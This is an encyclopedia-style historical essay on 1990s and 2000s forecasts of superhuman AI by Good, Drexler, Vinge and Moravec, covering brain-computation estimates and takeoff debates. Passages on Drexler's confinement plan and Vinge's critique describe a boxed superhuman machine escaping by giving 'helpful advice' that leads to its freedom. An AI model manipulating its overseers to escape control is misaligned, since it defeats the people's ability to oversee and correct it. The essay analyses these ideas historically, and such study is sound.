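# Optimistic and risk-focused forecasts of advanced AI in the 1990s and 2000s

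## Where the forecasts came from and how they were made

Between about 1990 and 2009, a small group of writers forecast that people would soon build machines more intelligent than themselves. The group included the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Several predicted the year it would happen. They disagreed about how soon the machines would come, how sudden the change would be, and what people would have to do beforehand to make it turn out well. Some expected an end to disease and scarcity, some feared human extinction, and several thought both outcomes were possible.

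The forecasts mostly shared a vocabulary. Human-level AI is a machine that can do intellectual work about as well as people can, though authors differ on the exact test. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) gives the usual definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, which outperform any individual at some tasks but cannot, for instance, hold a conversation in real time. The transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff, which is "hard" if it takes hours to months and "soft" if it takes years or decades. Uploading means scanning a particular human brain and running it as software. An upload on a fast computer would start out as the same mind thinking faster, which Bostrom counted as a weak form of superintelligence.

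The word "singularity" had more than one meaning, so two people could agree that a singularity was coming and have different events in mind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used it for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the unpredictability that follows. Kurzweil later used it for a period of extremely fast technological change around 2045.

### Good's intelligence explosion

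Most of these writers started from an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than its human builders could, and therefore one better than itself. That successor would be an even better designer, and so on. Good called this sequence an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

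Good added the proviso, often dropped from shortened quotations, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This is an odd condition, because the machine's owners would have to trust it before they had the means to check it. Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, traces the worry to 1951, when Alan Turing said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage.

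None of this made Good want to wait. His 1965 paper, as reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good's argument does not determine the pace of the explosion. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of redesigns fits into two years. If each redesign instead brings half the improvement of the one before, the total improvement never exceeds twice the first step. Good's premises are compatible with either case, and much of the later debate over hard and soft takeoffs was about which is closer to the truth.

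### Drexler and the machines that copy themselves

Many of the same readers had learned to think about runaway technology from K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book on a different subject. In *Part I* of its account of the field, the Foresight Institute traces the central idea to the physicist Richard Feynman, who proposed in 1959 that systems of microscopic machines could build products atom by atom. Drexler, who founded the institute, outlined a way to do this in a 1981 technical paper and then wrote the book for a general audience.

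In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler contrasted "bulk technology", which has made things from flint axes to silicon chips by handling huge numbers of atoms at once, with molecular nanotechnology, which would place atoms one at a time. His best evidence that nanotechnology could work came from biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by following instructions in RNA. Engineers who learned to design proteins could use them to build crude molecular tools, and use those tools to build better ones, until they had what Drexler called assemblers, devices able to build almost anything, including more assemblers.

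That last ability is what alarmed people. A factory can make only so much of a harmful product, but the number of self-copying devices doubles with each generation, so one escaped device can eventually matter as much as a million. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduces, Drexler imagined artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of his day, crowding out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" reducing the biosphere to dust within days. The scenario came to be known as "gray goo", and people continued to associate it with him. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper on how to manufacture safely at exponential rates, and the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) presented the paper as an answer to an "overactive" fear.

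Drexler argued against banning the research. A ban in one country would give the lead to another, perhaps a dictatorship. He saw nowhere to draw the line for a worldwide ban, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps and ordinary computing leads to AI in the same way. Inspectors could not enforce such a ban either, since replicators would be microscopic and software intangible. He wanted selective delay instead, while the democracies, which he expected to be ahead, prepared defences. They could limit release to assemblers that make fixed products and cannot copy themselves freely. Experiments could continue inside sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, built to incinerate their contents if anyone opened them. In the longer run he counted on "active shields", nanomachines that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria.

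AI comes into this plan as a tool. Drexler reasoned that if automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, a single year of their work would give the defenders a million years' worth of engineering. He thought such systems could be controlled by other AI systems, just as institutions already control other institutions. Vinge summarised the position as embedding superhuman devices in rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Drexler's examples of successful defence (immune systems against germs, police against criminals) pit opponents of a similar kind against each other, as he noted. People guarding something far cleverer than they are would not be in that position, so the plan depends on having some AI systems reliable enough to watch the rest. Drexler has kept to the general idea for four decades. In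 January 2025 he was still arguing in *AI Prospects* that people can get safety from advanced AI without having to trust it.

Forecasts of AI and fears about nanotechnology were also linked by the expectation that either technology would lead to the other. In a talk, the AI company Self-Aware Systems (2007) argued that nanotechnology would yield computers so fast that researchers could get AI by brute force, for example by modelling the human brain directly. If AI came first, it would solve the remaining design problems of nanotechnology. Either way, the second technology would follow within a few years. Anyone who accepted this had to treat a date for one technology as a rough date for the other, and to plan for the dangers of both at once.

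### Counting the brain's operations

Forecasters in the 1990s mostly used one procedure to derive a year from Good's argument. They estimated how many operations per second ("ops") the human brain performs, then extrapolated the growth of computing power to find the year when computers would match it, a point called hardware parity. Then they added an assumption about when someone would write the software.

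Bostrom's paper is a useful example because it shows the full calculation. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal. Signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, and he allowed 5 bits for each signal. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he wrote as 10^17 ops. He considered this close to an upper limit because the brain seems to use many neurons redundantly. His lower figure was 10^14 ops, which Moravec had estimated by scaling up the computing power needed to imitate the retina.

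The forecasters all relied on Moore's law to project the growth of computing power. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Later writers extended the law to processor speed, and Bostrom thought the most useful version tracked computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. In 1997 people quoted doubling times ranging from 12 to 18 months.

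The rest is one line of arithmetic:

years to parity = doubling time × log₂(brain's ops ÷ computer's ops)

The fastest computer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. Moravec's figure was about six doublings away, so Bostrom estimated that computers would reach parity between 2004 and 2008. The higher figure was about seventeen doublings away, which put parity in 2015 or 2024, depending on the doubling time.

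Much of the forecasters' confidence came from the fact that the predicted date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required. An estimate of the brain's computing power that is wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by only ten doublings, or 10 to 15 years. Some estimates differed by more than that. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines where a minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion, or 33 doublings, which would take 33 to 50 years. Most participants accepted Moravec's range of ten to forty years.

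The extrapolation was also uncertain. Bostrom gave Moore's law little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, so both of his later dates fell outside the period in which he trusted it. The forecasts also depended heavily on which computers they considered. Bostrom's dates were for the best supercomputer in the world, and he allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get one like it. Moravec used the same figure of 10^14 ops but asked when cheap machines would reach it, and arrived at the 2020s.

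The last step, estimating when the software would be ready, was by far the weakest, because forecasters had decades of hardware measurements to extrapolate but nothing comparable for software. Bostrom supposed that programmers could copy the basic principles by which the brain learns, once neuroscientists had found them, and for that he offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years. Vinge expected false starts and thought that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware far exceeded the brain's power. A forecaster could put the software lag at zero or at thirty years without contradicting any data, and that choice changed the predicted date more than most disputes about neurons did.

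In an October 2005 postscript to his paper, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain and comfortably on schedule. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He was wrong about backpropagation, a way of training artificial neural networks by passing errors backwards through them. His paper dismisses it as unable to scale beyond a few thousand neurons, but engineers use it to train the very large networks of the 2020s.

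### Disappointment, and a circle of readers

Some forecasters based their predictions on hardware because of AI's history. The field had promised a great deal in its early years, but in the 1970s and 1980s progress "nearly ground to a halt", in Bostrom's words. Moravec, whom Bostrom quotes at length, attributed the slowdown to a lack of computing power. In the mid-1960s AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers. Their funding then shrank about as fast as computers got cheaper, through $1 million machines in the 1970s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so for decades they worked at around 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), which he compared to the brain of an insect. By 1997 a personal computer exceeded 100 MIPS, and machines were reading text and recognising speech.

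The forecasters blamed thirty years of failure in AI on weak computers. This was a good explanation, and a convenient one, because computers were becoming more powerful, which made the past failures a reason for optimism. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the forecasters needed, because the failure of computers with the power of an insect's brain is no evidence that computers with the power of a human brain would soon think.

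Most of this discussion took place in the transhumanist movement rather than in academic AI, which was wary after its disappointments. In the late 1980s the British philosopher Max More created Extropianism, which Timelines' *Timeline of transhumanism* describes as a "hyper-optimistic" philosophy of overcoming every human limit, above all death. The Extropy Institute, with More as president, ran conferences and a mailing list. *History of transhumanism* shows More selling the proceedings of the 1995 conference on the list in 1997, at $30 a copy. The Extropians' politics were mostly libertarian. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom founded with the philosopher David Pearce in 1998, was more academic, and *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* classes it as liberal democratic.

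The two circles overlapped a good deal. In March 1998, Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' list to announce the first issue of the association's *Journal of Transhumanism* (Bostrom 1998, *ANNOUNCEMENT*). He advertised Moravec's paper on when computer hardware would match the human brain.

Moravec reviewed Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for *Technology Review* in the year it appeared (*Book Review*, 1986). Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote the book's foreword. Vinge drew on Good, Drexler and Moravec in a single essay, which Moravec put on his own website. Bostrom took his lower estimate from Moravec and thanked Robin Hanson for comments on the draft.

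So the people who would later look like opposing camps were reading the same few estimates, and the same person often expressed both hope and fear. Drexler wrote that nanotechnology and AI could bring the ultimate tools of destruction, but that with care people could make them the ultimate tools of peace. In his paper, Bostrom listed better medicines and relief from dull work among the rewards of superintelligence, then observed that somebody would probably build it even if nobody could guarantee it was harmless. Vinge, who admitted to "rampant technological optimism", said he would sometimes be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

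## Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, came to his forecast through writing science fiction. In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He thought this prospect already haunted some science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. In a list of his non-fiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

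Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the abstract, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

### The forecast and its basis

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid giving a date that kept moving, Vinge named specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, regardless of what follows from it. He attached no probability to the range.

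Vinge based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, citing Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), but did not explain how he derived the dates from that trend. Most participants at the 1992 Thinking Machines workshop accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same range. But Vinge expected the software to come only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain. If his dates came from estimates of when hardware would match the brain, they left little room for that delay.

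Vinge listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

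Vinge saw the number of possible routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence, and in 2010 he still called it one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity. The argument is weaker than it looks because the routes could all fail for the same reason. In 1993 he wrote that every route except the biological one depended on better hardware, and in notes added in 2003 he conceded that the biological one did too, indirectly.

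Vinge based his expectation of rapid change on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine the results of an action without taking it. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and people. Vinge thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

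Vinge expected some warning. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs until the long-predicted technological unemployment arrived. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He thought the delay had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The arrival of superhuman intelligence would probably still surprise people, perhaps including the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

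### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which are equivalent to human minds but run faster, from strongly superhuman minds, which also differ in quality. To show why speed might not be enough, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living."

Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would come. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying rates, some far beyond speech or writing. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He therefore claimed that the world afterwards would be unknowable. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview by Kelly (1995), he said this was why he used the word "singularity". He did not mean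 that any quantity would become infinite.

Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable met more resistance than his date did. In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from writers, several of whom thought that people could understand a good deal about superhuman minds. Bostrom added that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to bring it about in one way rather than another, which is a serious problem for Vinge because he wanted to give advice.

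In his replies, Vinge kept his intuition but fell back on a milder claim, that progress after the Singularity would be harder to understand than past progress. He had also come to think that a more ordinary kind of superhuman was plausible. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because it could draw on vast amounts of information processed below awareness. He added that if the transition was slow, speculating about such minds would be a matter of life and death.

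### What would have shown him wrong

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, or the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that computers cannot think. In either case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because chip designs would become too complex for human engineers and no machine intelligence would exist to take over the work. People would have very powerful computers, excellent at signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". The period would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

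Hardware progress did not level off. By 2010 the fastest computers performed more than 10^15 operations per second, and Vinge judged that hardware was still following the trend Moravec had projected. This supports Vinge's forecast only in part, since hardware can keep improving for years while nobody knows how to program a mind.

Vinge came to see this as the real weakness. In his 2003 notes he wrote that the 1993 essay had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which is that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never manage to organise it. He had already given the idea a half-joking formula in 1998, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, E, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

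E = k × log H

Under Moore's law, hardware power (H) doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling adds the same amount to log H, so software would improve by equal steps while hardware improved exponentially. A thousandfold increase in hardware would improve software by about ten steps. Vinge admitted that he had no measure of a software system's "effectiveness", so the formula describes a possible kind of failure but is not a prediction by itself.

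In 1998, when most AI forecasts relied on counting operations per second, Vinge was right to look at how people built large systems. If they kept using conventional engineering, with every step specified, he would bet against the Singularity. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described as animals. He expected people to trust such systems even with lives at stake, as they had long trusted dogs. The neural networks of the 2020s, which engineers train instead of writing out step by step, are much closer to the biological kind.

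Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described a scenario in which the Singularity never arrives. Ambitious software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails although physics would have allowed it to continue. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity is. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

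### Bans, confinement and rules

Could people prevent such a thing, or keep it under control? Vinge considered three proposals and rejected them all.

Vinge thought a ban would fail even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. His view that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, weakens this argument, because a government that believed it would see little advantage in building the machine before its rivals did.

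Vinge's argument works better for the intermediate steps toward superhuman machines. Each step benefits whoever takes it, and if researchers cannot tell which one will be fatal, they may take it without meaning to. That is a good reason to doubt a ban on superhuman machines alone, but it does not rule out an agreement to stop earlier, with inspections. Drexler had at least argued that inspectors could not do the job, whereas Vinge concluded from the strength of the temptation alone that the law would fail.

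Vinge argued against confinement in reply to Drexler's plan for isolating powerful machines. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house, with only limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge thought that after some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

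The speed difference is also a disadvantage for the prisoner. If its masters take a day to answer a question, the prisoner waits about 2,700 years. It has plenty of time to think about them but can learn very little about them, and its escape depends on knowing what they will believe. They can also slow its clock, or run it for a minute and then study what it wrote. Vinge's example shows that isolation is unreliable when people act on the machine's advice, which is the reason for keeping such a machine, but it does not show that every form of confinement must fail. A strongly superhuman prisoner would make a better case for that, but Vinge's example uses a weakly superhuman one.

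The remaining proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He gave up the idea with regret, calling a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities a wonderful dream.

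This argument assumes that safety always reduces a machine's ability, and that buyers care more about what a machine can do than about whether it will turn against them. The first assumption is plausible for prohibitions that stop a machine from doing what it would otherwise do, but much less plausible for a machine that has no wish to do harm. Vinge accepted elsewhere in the essay that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than a human one.

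The arguments against bans and against built-in rules both assume that somebody will always choose the more capable and more dangerous option. An enforceable agreement among the leading countries would weaken both arguments, as would one developer having a long lead over the rest. The argument against confinement also depends partly on competition, since the owners could run their machine slowly and carefully if they were not afraid of being overtaken.

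Vinge later described competition as even more dangerous. In his 2003 notes, he called an arms race between two countries the most nightmarish possibility, with the equivalent of decades of espionage compressed into the last few hours and all human judgement given up. In 1998 he had said that such a race might be a real extinction event. If so, even an imperfect agreement that slowed the race would be worth having, though he did not draw that conclusion.

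### Intelligence amplification

Vinge believed that people could still influence how the Singularity began, although he warned that the right way to do so might not be clear. He suggested paying more attention to intelligence amplification (IA), the use of computers, networks or biology to make people more intelligent. He thought IA was probably a much easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He did not want anyone to cut funding for AI.

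Most of the projects Vinge proposed were modest. One was to let human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, to encourage research on such teams as computer entries had encouraged research on chess programs. By 2003 the former world champion Garry Kasparov had developed matches between computer-assisted players, but as far as Vinge knew, ordinary tournaments still did not admit such teams. Vinge also wanted decision-support software that would take guidance from users as much as it advised them.

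A direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Connecting to the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Vinge suggested placing the electrodes while the brain was still forming, and trying this on animal embryos.

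Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that he had not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also have habits, evolved over millions of years, that make them treat competition as deadly, and a machine need not have these. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) offered two remedies for the same worry. He argued that governments should strongly encourage public research on IA, because they could not ban secret military research on it. He also argued that as many people as possible should benefit, because humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

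The remedies might prevent a small group from getting far ahead, but they would not make the amplified people less aggressive. Vinge mainly hoped that IA would help researchers keep up with events and think before they acted, even if it did not slow anything down. That hope depends on IA arriving gradually. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, since people are "naturally bloody-minded".

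IA also fitted the best outcome Vinge could imagine. People would become their own successors, and remembering their origins would temper whatever injustice occurred. Those who chose to remain unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps even allowed to feel like the masters of godlike slaves. Progress would continue in a golden age, and people might live as long as the universe.

Even this prospect troubled Vinge, because a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually have little in common with the person it had been. Speaking to Kelly, he compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. The dye would turn a bathtub of water blue and still be partly visible in a swimming pool, but continued growth would eventually be like emptying the thimble into the Atlantic.

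### The 1998 ranking and later statements

In a September 1998 discussion on the Extropians' mailing list, Vinge ranked possible outcomes by how he would bet on them, though he called such betting foolish. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small networked processors built into everyday objects. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification (IA) tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its technology as a single organism, which Vinge expected to develop gently.

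So the route Vinge recommended ranked below both a sudden transition and outright failure. He also hoped for a soft takeoff, which he said would be "ever so much safer". His definitions of hard and soft takeoffs varied. In 2003 he defined a hard takeoff as one that took a few hundred hours and a soft one as one that took decades, perhaps more than a century. By September 2005 he was using less than 100 hours for a hard takeoff and years for a soft one. He called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing", as difficult to plan for as an earthquake.

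In a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, which Gizmodo excerpted, Vinge gave two reasons to expect such an abrupt transition. Malicious programs such as the Slammer worm can spread extremely fast, and early humans changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals did. Neither reason supports a transition within hours very well, because a worm copies itself without becoming more intelligent, and humans took many thousands of years to dominate other animals.

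Vinge later presented the forecast more cautiously but did not change its dates. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised his audience not to buy "a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and to prepare instead for several scenarios, including the collapse of all computing and a state that uses computers to enforce every law. By then he was calling the Singularity the most likely non-disastrous outcome, which left open how likely the disasters were. In 2007 he thought a return to a Cold War-style nuclear standoff was very plausible and could well destroy civilisation.

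In 2003 he still considered the range from 2005 to 2030 reasonable, and in 2010 he told friends who asked that the Singularity was on schedule. By then he had also written that machines would have a reason to keep people around, since any kind of being can suffer a disaster and humans are "the all-purpose backup". He died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

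## Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis: machines as humanity's successors

Hans Moravec built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and Bostrom took the lower of his own two estimates of the brain's computing power from Moravec. Moravec expected robots to replace people as the dominant form of life on Earth, and he thought people should be glad about it. Hugo de Garis, who designed artificial neural networks, expected even more powerful machines. He thought people would go to war over whether to build them, and that the war would kill billions.

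Moravec's own trouble with robots led him to believe that AI needed more powerful computers. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls finishing a thesis at Stanford in 1978 on a robot that could see. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory there, held that existing computers lacked only the right programs. Working on computer vision convinced Moravec otherwise, because each image gave the machine a million points to process. He told Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, that by 1979 his robot could reach its destination three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet.

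### The retina estimate

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job, so he could compare the two. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. This gives:

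retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops

Dividing the total among 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 instructions per second for each, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at once without copying individual cells.

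The multiplication by 100,000 is the doubtful step. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec started from the same figure for the retina but arrived at only 10 million MIPS for the brain, so he must have multiplied by 10,000. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly optimised structure and may be a poor guide to the densely connected cortex. He also preferred to compare numbers of neurons, by which the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. (This smaller ratio would mean that Moravec's estimate was too high, although Sandberg wrote that it would mean the estimate was too low.) Sandberg made his own rough calculation from the links between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

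Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can build one large neuron or two small ones with the same resources. He granted that the retina might compute more than average for its size, because vision is so important, or less, because the need to stay transparent limited its design. He therefore did not know whether his estimate was too high or too low. A hundredfold error would move his date by about seven doublings of computer power, or seven to ten years.

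Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was doing the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. But he had no independent measure of that efficiency. If he had put the brain at a billion MIPS, he could have assumed an efficiency of one three-hundredth, and the match would have seemed to support that estimate equally well.

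### Waiting for a $1,000 brain

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's power within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because scientists needed them for calculations that no other machine could do. He also saw no sense in spending $20 million on an artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought human-level machines would pay only when they cost less than people, for example, when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

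David Villa, another peer commentator, thought the $20 million would be well spent because it would show that human-level AI was possible. He added that $30 or $40 million might buy a machine more intelligent than people, which could then produce cheaper ones. Moravec answered that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions, and that hardly anyone outside a small circle expected AI to repay it. This was a fair description of research funding in 1998, but his predicted date depended on funders remaining that reluctant for thirty years. In the 2020s, companies spent far more on computers for AI without waiting for the $1,000 machine.

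According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a personal computer of 1997 ran at just over 100 MIPS. It had to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings:

doubling every 12 months: 1997 + 20 years = 2017

doubling every 18 months: 1997 + 30 years = 2027

Moravec thought computers had doubled in power every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that last rate, suitable machines would appear in 2017, but he wrote that "at the present rate" they would appear in the 2020s, and that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he again described yearly doubling but allowed 30 or 40 years for a millionfold increase, which implies a doubling time of 18 to 24 months. He did not explain the extra time, which made his forecast more cautious than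 his own growth curve.

To get from fast computers to intelligent ones, Moravec relied on the claim that AI programs improve about as quickly as researchers get faster machines. Hanson argued that if progress depended on the computer each researcher had, a funding agency could speed it up by dismissing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

Moravec responded with a small model in which a thousand researchers, whose $100,000 computers double in power every year, produce human-level AI in year 20. Dismissing half of them and spending the money on better machines for the rest moves the date to year 19, and keeping only ten moves it to year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make all the discoveries needed, because much of the work was trial and error and a lot depended on luck. Hanson pointed out that if large teams worked as efficiently as small ones, the best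 plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Hanson's other, more damaging objection was that programs had improved along with hardware in fields, such as chess and speech recognition, that many AI researchers had avoided because computing power seemed to limit progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, and faster computers would not necessarily help with those. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but he still thought hardware determined the pace of progress at the time.

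### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected a commercial robot industry to pay for developing robots through trial and error. Revenue from each generation would finance the next, and robots would gain abilities in roughly the order that animals had evolved them. He published versions of the plan in 1993 and 1999.

| Generation | What it adds | 1993 forecast | 1999 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
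| First, like a reptile | Runs programs for simple chores | 1,000 MIPS, 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS, by 2010 |
| Second, like a mouse | Learns from success and failure | 30,000 MIPS, 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS |
| Third, like a monkey | Rehearses actions in a simulation | 1 million MIPS, 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS |
| Fourth, like a human | Reasons and generalises | 3 million MIPS, 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS, by 2040 |

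First-generation robots would clean and deliver things but fail in situations their programs did not cover. The second generation would have separate programs that rewarded success, such as finishing a job quickly, and punished mistakes, such as breaking something. Third-generation robots would practise in simulations that included the feelings and preferences of people around them. In Moravec's example, someone asks such a robot why there are candles on the table, and it replies that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. Adding powerful reasoning programs would produce the fourth generation, which he was sure would outperform people at everything.

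The table shows that the dates depended only loosely on the estimates of computing power. In a 1993 article, Moravec gave his human-class robot less than a third of the power that he thought a brain needed. By 1999 he had raised the robot's requirement more than thirtyfold, but he still gave the date as 2040. Computers had begun to improve faster in the meantime, which made up some of the difference.

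Moravec's predicted dates moved later over time. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted "human equivalence in 40 years", or about 2028, and expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2040 and surpass people by 2050, so his forecast had slipped by about twelve years in eleven. His dates for early robots slipped too. In an interview that Molloy (2001) reposted as *Robots Rising*, Moravec expected specialised robots in many homes by 2008 and told doubters to "just wait and see". In a later talk, *Robots*, he moved the first universal robots from 2010 to 2020.

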